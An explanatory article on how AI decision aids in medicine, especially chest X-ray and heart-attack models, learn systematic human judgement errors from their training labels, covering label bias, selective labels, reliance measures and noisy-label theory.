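# AI decision aids that inherit human judgement errors

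## What a decision aid is and how its errors are described

An AI decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction, a recommendation or a critique and leaves the final decision to that person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) gives clinical diagnosis, credit assessment and court decisions as examples. Many aids learn their task from records of people's past decisions. If those people regularly made a certain mistake, the aid can learn it and repeat it in advice to someone who was already likely to make it. When the advice matches that person's own judgement, they have little reason to recheck it.

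In chest radiography, a decision aid can show the radiologist, beside the X-ray, the probability that the patient has each of several conditions. The probabilities come from a model trained on earlier radiologists' readings. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this arrangement with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. The radiologists reported how likely a condition was, then chose whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They worked with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never received, did improve their accuracy.

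### How the aid learns

The AI in that experiment goes back to *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which gathered 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital. Each X-ray served as a training example and needed a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce. A program produced the labels from the reports that radiologists had written at the time, without anyone rereading the X-rays. It searched each report for 14 kinds of observation, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and marked them as present, absent or uncertain.

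Training then fits the model to the labels. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which takes in the pixels of an X-ray and puts out a probability for each observation. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the labels and adjusts the numbers to shrink a penalty. For one observation with label *y* (1 for present, 0 for absent) and predicted probability *p*, the penalty is

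−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

When the label is "present", the penalty is about 0.1 if the model outputs 0.9 and about 2.3 if it outputs 0.1. The formula does not include the patient's true condition. If there is fluid around the lung but the label reads "absent", a high probability of fluid receives a large penalty, and training pushes the model away from the right answer.

A threshold turns the probability into advice. In the decision model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, that ratio is 1/9, and the radiologist should act on any probability above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Their participants saw the probabilities and applied their own thresholds, whereas an aid that only flags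 suspicious X-rays has a threshold built in. A radiologist who ignores a flag may therefore assign the same probability of disease as the aid but use a higher threshold because they are less willing to tolerate false alarms.

### Truth, label and judgement

A patient's true condition, the label in the dataset and a radiologist's reading of the image can all differ. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", from which the labelling program extracted the label "pneumonia". For the same paper, two board-certified radiologists checked 240 labelled images, half from CheXpert and half from MIMIC-CXR, a similar collection from a Boston hospital. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each collection. On about 20% of the images, one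 radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it. The sample was small and gave rare and common conditions equal weight, so these figures are a poor guide to the error rate across the full datasets.

Most of these faults arose when the program turned the report into a label. In the CheXpert half, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 images, and for 64 of those the original report supported the radiologist. In those 64 cases, the program had misread a report that was probably right. An inherited judgement error instead arises when the program accurately copies a report that is wrong, so comparing labels with reports cannot reveal it.

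Finding an error requires a reference standard, the answers that researchers treat as true when they score people and aids. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient, averaged their probabilities, and counted a condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. They state explicitly that this is not ground truth. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it selectively, depending on what the radiologist recommended. Averaging five assessments will usually correct for one specialist's mistake, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all five make.

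### Random and systematic error

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, of which 500 show fluid around the lung and 500 do not. A clerk enters the wrong label for one X-ray in ten, whatever it shows, so 50 in each group are mislabelled. At a second hospital with the same mix, the clerk makes no mistakes and the radiologists never raise a false alarm, but they overlook 100 small pockets of fluid. Both sets of labels are 90% accurate. The first hospital's errors are random label noise, because they are equally likely in either direction and for any kind of case. The second hospital has label bias, which means its labels are wrong more often in one direction and for one kind of patient.

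Asking for more opinions helps the hospitals reduce careless errors, but not errors that all the labellers share. If three equally careless clerks work independently and the majority decides, the label is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake on the same X-ray. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the errors fall from 100 to about 28. Three radiologists who all learned to overlook small pockets of fluid still miss the same 100, because none of them votes for the correct label.

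Real X-ray models make errors that lean in one direction. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public datasets and on all three combined, then measured how often the models found nothing wrong with ill patients. In MIMIC-CXR this happened more often to women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and those on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. False alarms were less common in these groups, whereas models that were only noisier for them would have made more of both errors. The pattern was different in one dataset, from a research hospital that selects its patients, where men and patients over 80 fared worst. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that missed illness and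 false alarms also moved in opposite directions in a newer kind of model, which handles text as well as images.

The cause is harder to establish than the direction. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that their labels come from clinical records, and that doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups. But illness is also rarer in some groups, especially the young. Even a well-calibrated model with a single threshold would tend to miss a larger share of the ill patients in such a group and raise fewer false alarms.

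### The four outcomes of advice

Once the aid has given its advice, it is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Aid is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting the aid's advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice or giving it too little weight. A radiologist who spots a collapsed lung but drops the diagnosis because the aid gave it a 3% probability is over-relying.

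Complementarity means that the person and the aid together are more accurate than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing the error, or loss, of the human, the AI and the team, in a condition that amounts to *L*(team) < min(*L*(human), *L*(AI)). Suppose a radiologist and an aid each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 X-rays. Both are right on 75, only the aid is right on 10, only the radiologist is right on 5, and both are wrong on 10. Alone, the radiologist scores 80 and the aid 85. When they work together, the radiologist keeps the shared answer wherever the two agree, takes the aid's advice on 8 of the 10 where only the aid is right, and rejects it on 3 of the 5 where only the aid is wrong. The team then scores 75 + 8 + 3 = 86, which meets the condition because it is higher than either score alone.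 If the radiologist rejects the aid's advice on only 1 of those 5, the team scores 84, which is better than the radiologist alone but worse than the aid alone.

The second result is closer to what experiments find. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, where *g* is the difference in standard deviations). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did the same for generative AI, using 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, they again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The newer analysis leaves out simple classifiers, so the older one is the better guide to X-ray aids. Results varied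 widely between experiments in the newer analysis, and neither average predicts what will happen in a given clinic.

Steyvers and Kumar distinguish two reasons for the shortfall. Sometimes the person adds too little to what the aid provides, so even perfect use of its advice would not beat the aid alone. In other cases the person and the aid together could beat the aid alone, but the person chooses badly between their own opinion and the aid's. The radiologists with access to clinical history look like the second case, since they had useful information that the AI did not.

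The 10 X-rays that both get wrong are shared errors, cases that the person and the aid get wrong in the same way. Because of these errors, a radiologist who picked the right side of every disagreement would still score only 90. To score higher, the radiologist would have to change an answer that the aid also gave.

Researchers do not agree on how to count these cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten took what the reviewers call the traditional view, in which any final answer that matches wrong advice counts as over-reliance, including shared errors. Another ten used a newer measure, which scores only the cases where the person's first judgement differs from the advice. According to von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, the reason for this restriction is that when the two agree from the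 start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or on their own judgement. The restriction is sound for measuring reliance, but it means that an experiment can report perfect reliance while the radiologist and the aid keep missing the same 10 X-rays.

The table grades reliance by outcome, which requires hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates this from grading by strategy, which depends on whether the aid could be expected to do better than the person. If a radiologist follows an aid with a far better record than their own in one of the rare cases where it is wrong, that is over-reliance when graded by outcome but sensible when graded by strategy.

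### Where the concern comes from

The oldest strand is human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. As computers took over monitoring in cockpits, power plants and intensive care units, researchers described automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Experiments with pilots and other participants later measured it. In the typical cockpit case, the fault originates in the machine, and the crew can detect it by checking other instruments.

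In health economics, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer argued that medical records measure what doctors looked for and wrote down rather than illness itself, so a model trained on them can automate the doctors' mistakes. The obvious way for a person to check such an aid is against their own judgement, which may have the same fault.

The most recent strand comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, so the ratings act as labels. When the answers become too hard for people to judge unaided, developers can give the raters AI assistance. Methods like this for supervising AI systems on hard-to-judge tasks are called scalable oversight. The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, includes systematic human error in such methods. An assisted rater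 is in much the same position as the radiologist, except that the rater's decision is used directly to train the next model.

### The hope that an aid corrects human error

A model that learns from people need not make as many mistakes as they do. Irvin and colleagues tested their model on 500 X-ray examinations, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer, and compared it with three other radiologists. The model was more accurate than each of the three at detecting enlarged hearts, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, but it did not beat their majority vote. All three were more accurate than the model on partial lung collapse. On four of the five conditions tested, the model was also at least as accurate as labels extracted from the original reports, the kind of labels it had learned from, even when uncertain labels were counted in the way that most favoured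 the reports. This is probably because mistakes scattered over thousands of reports largely cancel out in training, as the three clerks' mistakes did. The test cannot show whether the model also avoided mistakes that radiologists have in common, because radiologists supplied the correct answers.

Training an aid on better data may also improve the judgement of the person using it. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a task in which people tend to neglect how common each disease is. An aid trained on data with too many dengue cases reinforced this tendency, while one trained on balanced data seems to have lessened it. The study was small, and the training data were synthetic.

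The case for correction is strongest when the labels come from something other than the judgement the aid is meant to support, such as a biopsy or a later scan, but such labels are scarce in chest radiography.

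## How human judgement errors get into the training labels

Human judgement can enter a dataset's labels when people examine each example and supply the answer. It can also enter when developers reuse a decision that someone made for another purpose, such as a diagnosis in a patient's medical record. Even a laboratory result depends on judgement if it exists only for the patients whom a doctor chose to test.

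### Labels that people supply directly

Ophthalmologists examine photographs of the eye for subtle signs of retinal damage from diabetes. *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) describes a Google system that learned to read these photographs at least as accurately as physicians. The label for each photograph was the majority opinion of several ophthalmologists. If most of them overlook the same early sign, the label is "healthy", and a model that also overlooks it is marked correct. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (Obermeyer, 2023) warns that training on human labels automates human judgement and can repeat its errors on a much larger scale.

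A short calculation shows how much error remains when more people label each case. Suppose *n* radiologists each measure the width of a heart on an X-ray, and the label is the average of their measurements. Each measurement is the true width, plus a bias *b* that all the radiologists share, plus a random error with variance σ². The random errors of any two radiologists have correlation ρ, which is above zero if, for instance, a blurred edge on the X-ray misleads both.

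Averaging does nothing to *b*. The random errors contribute *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, so the variance of their average is [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²]/*n*², which simplifies to ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*. The expected squared error of the label is therefore

*b*² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

Only the last term shrinks as the number of raters grows. If radiologists share a bias of 5 mm and their random errors have a standard deviation of 10 mm and no correlation, a single radiologist has an expected squared error of 25 + 100 = 125 mm², or a typical error of about 11 mm. Averaging 25 radiologists reduces the squared error to 25 + 4 = 29 mm², or a typical error of 5.4 mm. The random part falls from 10 mm to 2 mm, but the bias remains, so the typical error can never go below 5 mm. With a correlation of 0.2, there is another 20 mm² of squared error that adding raters cannot remove, and the typical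 error of the 25 radiologists rises to 6.9 mm.

The average of 25 measurements also looks more trustworthy than it is. If the measurements are uncorrelated, an interval of two standard errors on either side of the average would typically run from 1 mm to 9 mm above the true width, and so exclude it. No one could detect this from the measurements alone. Adding radiologists who trained elsewhere might help if their bias is in the opposite direction, but adding more from the same school would not.

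### Mistakes and ambiguous cases

The formula assumes that each case has one right answer and that every departure from it is an error. Many people who study labelling object that some cases are ambiguous, and that two raters who disagree may both have good reasons. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish mistakes from ambiguity and reasonable disagreement. It splits labelling error into components with different causes, an approach borrowed from survey research, which has long treated people's answers as imperfect measurements.

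They illustrate these with factual claims that two annotators, the people who supply the labels, mark as true, false or unverifiable on two occasions.

- A claim can be hard for everyone. Both annotators call it "unverifiable" that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, when the right label is "false".
- Annotators can differ in lasting ways, such as medical knowledge. One of them is right both times about whether a lack of vitamin D raises the risk of fractures, and the other is wrong both times.
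- The same annotator can also be inconsistent. One correctly accepts on the first occasion that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it on the second, perhaps because of tiredness or distraction.

With more annotators, a majority vote would soon correct the slip about Venus, and it would settle the vitamin D claim if most of them knew the answer. It would not help with the coffee claim if most people find that claim confusing in the same way.

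For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues add a component for stable differences in interpretation. Two people who disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive may each be applying their own standard correctly and consistently.

The researchers analysed 500 pairs of sentences to see which components matter in practice. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained each choice in writing. Two months later the same four returned to judge all the labels and explanations under blinded conditions. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the errors depended more on the sentence pairs than on the annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 between pairs and 0.30 between annotators on the statistical model's log-odds scale. The odds of an error were about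 nine times higher for ambiguous pairs, but some of that association is built in because the researchers had identified ambiguity partly from the annotations themselves.

The result reversed when the study defined an error as a label that its own annotator later rejected. Differences between annotators then had a standard deviation of 1.19, and differences between items almost disappeared, at 0.05. Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on the ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement came from consistent differences in how people read the sentences. They also caution that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut, such as judging by how many words the two sentences have in common. The study covered four annotators and one task, so it demonstrates the method but is a weak basis for claims about labelling in general.

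The objection is right about disagreement, because a developer who treats every minority label as a mistake will throw away legitimate views. It is much weaker against shared errors, which produce no disagreement. If all four annotators are misled by the same shortcut, the consensus label is wrong, but the analysis counts all four answers as correct. A patient either has fluid around the lung or does not, even if the X-ray is too poor for anyone to tell. Evidence from outside the raters' opinions would settle such a case, and medical records of what later happened to patients seem to provide it.

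### Recorded diagnoses

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) show why records are a doubtful substitute. They trained a model to predict which emergency patients were having a stroke. According to Beer's summary in *On the Hazards of Proxies II*, the data covered about 200,000 visits to one hospital's emergency department. The inputs were demographic details and each patient's diagnoses from the previous year, and the label was a stroke diagnosis in the week of the visit. The model was a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds the weights up, so anyone can see which inputs raise the predicted risk most.

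An earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease were among the strongest predictors of stroke, as doctors would expect. But so were accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, sinusitis and colon cancer screening. The last two have no obvious way of causing a stroke.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that the model had learned to predict heavy use of medical care as well as stroke. A stroke enters the record only if the patient notices symptoms and seeks care, and a doctor then orders tests and makes the diagnosis. People who see a doctor about their sinuses or go for cancer screening use medical care a lot, so their strokes are more likely to be recorded. In an emergency department, an aid like this would give low scores to people who rarely see a doctor, whose strokes are the most likely to be missing from the data.

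The odd predictors do not prove this on their own, because people who have more tests may also be less healthy in ways that the data do not capture. But other studies show that diagnoses depend on how thoroughly doctors look for disease. An analysis of US regional differences by Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, reported by MIT News (2017), found that the standard measure of recorded illness overstates how sick people are in Miami and understates it in Minneapolis. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), using 1.37 million emergency visits in Florida, found that doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients, mostly because they tested those patients less. Physician's Weekly reports that emergency departments were about seven times more likely to misdiagnose a stroke and send the patient home untreated if the patient was under 45. If a model were trained on these records, many real strokes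 would be labelled "no stroke", disproportionately those in young and Black patients, which is an example of label bias.

Human judgement can also distort measurements. Boone (2023) studied blood pressure readings from 257 public clinics in Chile, where a reading above a fixed threshold leads to a diagnosis of hypertension. At about a tenth of the clinics, staff recorded suspiciously many readings just under the threshold. Up to 62% of the patients who should have had readings just above the threshold appeared in the records just below it. Blood pressure readings at these clinics therefore partly reflect whether staff wanted to make the diagnosis, though a developer might well treat them as objective labels.

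A past decision can also change both a patient's health and what gets recorded about it. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, give the example of a patient whom a hospital might enrol in a closer-care programme. Without the programme, the patient has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. With it, the patient has no heart attack, but a doctor mistakenly diagnoses one. The record is wrong in both cases, but the direction of the error depends on the hospital's decision. They also reanalysed an algorithm that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Among patients without high need, costs wrongly indicated high need for 64% of those enrolled and 37% of those not enrolled. The overall rate was also 37%, so a single correction for the whole dataset would suit the patients who were not enrolled but be badly wrong for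 those who were.

### Results that exist only for tested patients

Developers can avoid relying on a doctor's opinion by using the result of a definitive test as the label. But then they have no label for patients the doctor decided not to test. Researchers call labels like these selective labels, because someone's earlier decision determined which cases have one.

Suppose 100 patients arrive with nausea and 10 of them are having a heart attack. Doctors test the 20 who look most unwell and find 4 heart attacks. The other 6 are among the 80 patients who go home. A model trained only on the tested patients will estimate the risk at 4 in 20, or 20%. If the developer instead includes the untested patients and labels them healthy, the estimate will be 4 in 100, or 4%. The true risk is 10%, and more data from the same doctors would not bring either estimate closer to it.

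In this example the tested patients are the riskier ones, but tested patients can also be less risky than untested ones. *Screening and Selection* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) examined the US recommendation that women start having mammograms at 40. The women who had mammograms because of the recommendation were less likely to have breast cancer than the women who never had one. A model trained on their mammograms would tend to underestimate the risk for women who don't get screened. A developer therefore cannot correct selective labels by assuming that doctors and patients generally choose the right people to test.

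### Over-testing and under-testing for heart attacks

In a later study, *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) found a way to examine doctors' choices despite the missing labels. They looked at how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack, meaning a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Two simple tests can raise suspicion but cannot confirm a blockage: an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that dying heart muscle releases. To confirm a blockage, a cardiologist has to put an instrument into the arteries, which is expensive and carries its own risks. Some patients first have a stress test, which shows how the heart copes with exertion.

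The data covered 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or the invasive procedure after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients went on to have a blockage treated, which the researchers counted as a positive result. They trained a model to predict that result from 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, then applied it to patients held out of training. They used the model to find groups of patients in whom the doctors might be making mistakes, then checked what had happened to those patients rather than assuming that the model was right wherever it disagreed with the doctors.

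Over-testing was fairly easy to establish because every tested patient has a result. About 1% of tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk had a positive result, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which US health economists would usually consider acceptable, but it cost about $1.35 million for the fifth of patients at lowest risk. About 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for good value.

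The doctors also left many patients with high predicted risk untested. Even in the highest-risk group, they tested only 38.3%. Selective labels are a serious obstacle here. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the remaining high-risk patients would produce 2,738 positive results, ten times the 266 that the doctors had found in the same held-out data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible. The doctors had seen and spoken to the patients, and they had ECGs that the model lacked. When the researchers added ECG recordings for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, and for all the untested patients at highest risk.

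The researchers then looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days, counting deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart damage that doctors diagnosed late. Under widely used clinical rules, doctors should consider testing when the risk of such an event reaches 2%. Among untested patients in the two highest of ten risk groups, 8.26% had one. If the doctors had known something reassuring about these patients, the rate should have been low.

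The doctors seem to have overlooked the possibility of a heart problem in the untested patients whom the model flagged, rather than recognising the danger and deciding that the patients were too frail for treatment. These patients were 58.5 years old on average, about the same as the tested patients, while patients with a known reason to avoid treatment averaged 68.5. The lack of ECGs is stronger evidence. Doctors order an ECG for anyone they suspect of having a blockage, frail or not, because it also guides medication and monitoring. Among high-risk untested patients who had not had an ECG, 4.3% went on to have one of these events, as did 6.6% of those without a troponin test.

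The most direct evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some emergency teams test more readily than others, and which team a patient sees depends largely on when they arrive. Across all patients, arriving during a shift that tested more made no detectable difference to health. Among the fifth of patients at highest predicted risk, mortality over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least, a reduction of roughly a third. This estimate is valid only if the shifts differed in no other way that affected survival. Other patients did not benefit, which makes it less likely that the high-testing teams simply gave better care to everyone. The estimate also cannot show whether testing would help patients whom no team would have tested.

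Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a similar mix of over-testing and under-testing in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. Those data did not include ECG or troponin results, so they are weaker evidence about what the doctors knew.

### What the doctors got wrong

Financial incentives could explain the over-testing, because a doctor who earns money from each test has a lower threshold for ordering one. But incentives cannot explain why high-risk patients go untested. For both errors to occur, doctors must be misjudging who is at risk.

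One reason for the errors is that doctors seem to use too simple a picture of risk. The researchers built models with different numbers of variables and compared how well they predicted test results and doctors' decisions about whom to test. A model with 224 variables best predicted the test results, but one with only 49 best predicted whom the doctors tested. The extra variables helped to predict who had a blockage but had no detectable bearing on the doctors' decisions. Doctors gave roughly appropriate weight to most of the 49 variables and appeared to neglect many others that matter little individually but a good deal together.

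Doctors also gave some information too much weight. They were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients with chest pain than other patients with the same predicted risk. They generally relied too much on symptoms and demographic details, which they learn first, and too little on past laboratory results and vital signs.

Much of the effect of symptoms seems to come from how closely they match the stereotype of a heart attack. Psychologists call this representativeness: people judge how likely something is by how much it resembles a typical case. For a symptom *M*, the study measures it as

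Pr(*M* | blockage) / Pr(*M* | no blockage)

A symptom can be much more common in people with a blockage than in people without one and still leave the patient at low risk, because blockages are rare. Doctors who go by how typical the symptoms are, rather than by the patient's risk, will test too many patients with typical symptoms and too few with symptoms such as nausea or dizziness, which are more common in people without a blockage. The 7% of patients with the most typical symptoms were 16.2 percentage points more likely to be tested than their overall risk could explain. Once the researchers accounted for typical symptoms, symptoms in general made little further difference to testing.

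Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this part of their work exploratory, since a symptom in the record may accompany something that only the doctor could see. But if they are right, heart attacks without chest pain are less likely to be labelled at all, and a developer who counts untested patients as healthy will label many of them "no heart attack". These mistakes depend on symptoms that the model also receives as inputs, so it can learn to predict the mistakes.

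## What a model learns from systematically wrong labels

A model trained on labels learns how often people give each answer to each kind of case. Mistakes in the labels therefore change what it learns, and for a yes/no task a short formula gives the size of the change.

Take all the X-rays that look the same to the model, and suppose that a share *q* of them have the label "present". If the model outputs the probability *p* for every one of them, the average training penalty is

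−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

The expected training loss is smallest when the model's output equals the share of positive labels among similar X-rays. With enough examples, training moves the output towards that share, which may not be the share of patients who are ill.

### How wrong labels move the cut-off

Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a patient with X-ray *x* has the condition. Suppose labellers mark a share *e*₀ of healthy patients as ill and a share *e*₁ of ill patients as healthy. A positive label can arise because the patient is ill and the labeller notices, which has probability (1 − *e*₁)*p*(*x*), or because the patient is healthy and the labeller raises a false alarm, which has probability *e*₀(1 − *p*(*x*)). Adding the two gives what the model learns in place of *p*(*x*):

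(1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)*p*(*x*) + *e*₀

If the aid flags every X-ray for which this output exceeds one half, solving for *p*(*x*) shows that it flags a patient only when

*p*(*x*) > (½ − *e*₀) / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived this cut-off in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assuming that *e*₀ and *e*₁ add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, ill and healthy patients are equally likely to get a positive label, so the labels contain no information about who is ill.

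| Labelling errors | Output for a patient who is certainly ill | True probability needed for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both directions | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Experts miss 30% of ill patients | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Experts miss half of ill patients | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose 100 patients have X-rays that look alike, and 60 of them have fluid around the lung. If the experts miss 30% of such patients and raise no false alarms, they label 42 of the X-rays "present". The model therefore outputs 0.42 for each X-ray. An aid that flags only outputs above 0.5 would flag none of them, although each patient is more likely than not to have fluid. If the experts miss half of the patients with fluid, the output can never exceed 0.5, so the aid never flags anyone.

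The errors in these examples compress the model's probabilities but leave the patients in the right order, because the output still rises with the true risk. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that a model trained on such labels makes the same decisions as one trained on correct labels if its threshold is set correctly. A developer who knew both error rates could therefore undo the compression.

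Equal error rates are harmless only at a threshold of 50%. If 20% of labels are wrong in each direction, the model's output never falls below 20%, so an aid with a 10% threshold would flag everyone. A radiologist who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would want that 10% threshold. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) show in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that a threshold *t* on the true probability corresponds to *t* + *f*(1 − 2*t*) on the labels, where *f* is the error rate in each direction, so the 10% threshold corresponds to 26%. If the aid displays its probabilities, a patient with no chance of disease would appear to have a 20% risk.

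With more than two possible answers, random errors do little damage to the model's choice of answer. Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, proved that the standard training penalty tolerates errors that are equally likely to produce any of the wrong answers, contrary to what many earlier papers had stated. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that some neural networks tolerate such errors up to the theoretical limit. With ten possible answers, the correct one remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. These results apply to large datasets, and random errors still mean that the model needs more examples to reach the same accuracy.

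### Errors that follow a pattern

The analysis so far applies when the error rates are the same for every patient. Menon and colleagues also give a version of the formula in which *e*₀ and *e*₁ depend on *x*, so each kind of case can have its own cut-off.

In the hospital example, the radiologists miss fluid in 100 of the 500 patients who have it. They miss every small pocket and no large ones. For a small pocket *e*₁ is therefore 1, and the model learns a probability of zero however plainly the fluid shows. Lowering the threshold does not help, because these patients rank no higher than the healthy ones. If the radiologists instead missed a random 20% of the 500 patients, the cut-off would rise to ½ ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and the aid would still flag every clear case.

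A model can learn errors that are concentrated in certain cases only if its input lets it tell those cases apart. If it could not distinguish small pockets from large ones, it would spread the radiologists' misses over both. Recorded symptoms would let a model distinguish heart attacks without chest pain from those with it.

Errors also cluster in cases that are hard for everyone, but these usually do less damage. Menon and colleagues prove that the model still ranks patients correctly if labelling errors are most common where the true probability is close to one half and become rarer as cases become clearer, given a further technical condition. Mistakes do the most damage on cases with a clear answer and a recognisable appearance. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) makes the more general point, for any number of possible answers, that how well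 a model can recover the truth depends on where the errors fall as well as on how many there are.

### Imaging experiments with biased labels

Researchers can test these predictions by deliberately adding errors to good labels. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, did this with brain scans in which experts had outlined tumours. They evaluated the models with the Dice score, twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. Random distortions of the outlines, larger than any realistic mistake, lowered the score by only 4% to 6%. Moving every outline five pixels in the same direction lowered it by about 10%, and moving them an unrealistic 30 pixels lowered it by about 53% in three of the four kinds of model tested.

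The comparison makes random errors look somewhat less harmful than they are. The researchers distorted the outline differently each time they showed the model a scan, so the distortions averaged out to the correct outline over many rounds of training. A real annotator's mistake stays the same in every round. When the researchers permanently gave some scans the outline from a different scan, the model did worse than if they had discarded those scans.

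Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested whether a model trained on labels that are wrong in one group repeats the error only in that group. They used about 192,000 mammograms and trained models to tell dense breast tissue from less dense tissue. In one group of images at a time, they changed the labels of 30% of the patients in the second-densest of four categories from "dense" to "not dense". Some groups consisted of images from one manufacturer's scanners, and a model could identify these groups perfectly. For comparison, they also split the images at random into three groups that a model could not tell apart.

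When the mislabelled images came from Fujifilm scanners, under 3% of the dataset, the model's detection rate for dense tissue fell from 92% to 75% on Fujifilm images but hardly changed on other manufacturers' images. When the mislabelled images belonged to one of the random groups, the detection rates for all three groups stayed within a percentage point of their original values. This fits the theory, since the model could associate the error with Fujifilm images but not with a group it could not recognise.

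The results were much worse when the labels used to set the threshold had the same bias. The researchers set the threshold so that the model would flag as dense 10% of the images labelled "not dense" in a separate validation set. If some of those images are really dense, the model's correct answers on them count as false alarms, and the threshold has to rise to bring the rate back to 10%. When the biased labels were on images from Hologic scanners, which made up 89% of the dataset, the same model's detection rate for Hologic images was 90% with correct validation labels and 52% with biased ones.

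Stanley and colleagues assumed that the original labels were right, and they used scanners rather than groups of people. But they point out that models can identify a patient's self-reported race almost perfectly from a chest X-ray. If doctors underdiagnose one racial group, a model could in principle learn that error as readily as it learned the Fujifilm one.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that biased labels also hid the harm they caused. The researchers used 30,000 photographs of faces, shrinking the outlines on a chosen share of the women's photographs and leaving the men's unchanged. They measured accuracy as the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the total area the two cover. Against the correct outlines, the model's accuracy was 5.5 percentage points lower for women than for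 men when half of the women's outlines were too small, and 17 points lower when three quarters were. Against the biased outlines, the gap shrank from 11.4 to 10 points over the same increase in bias.

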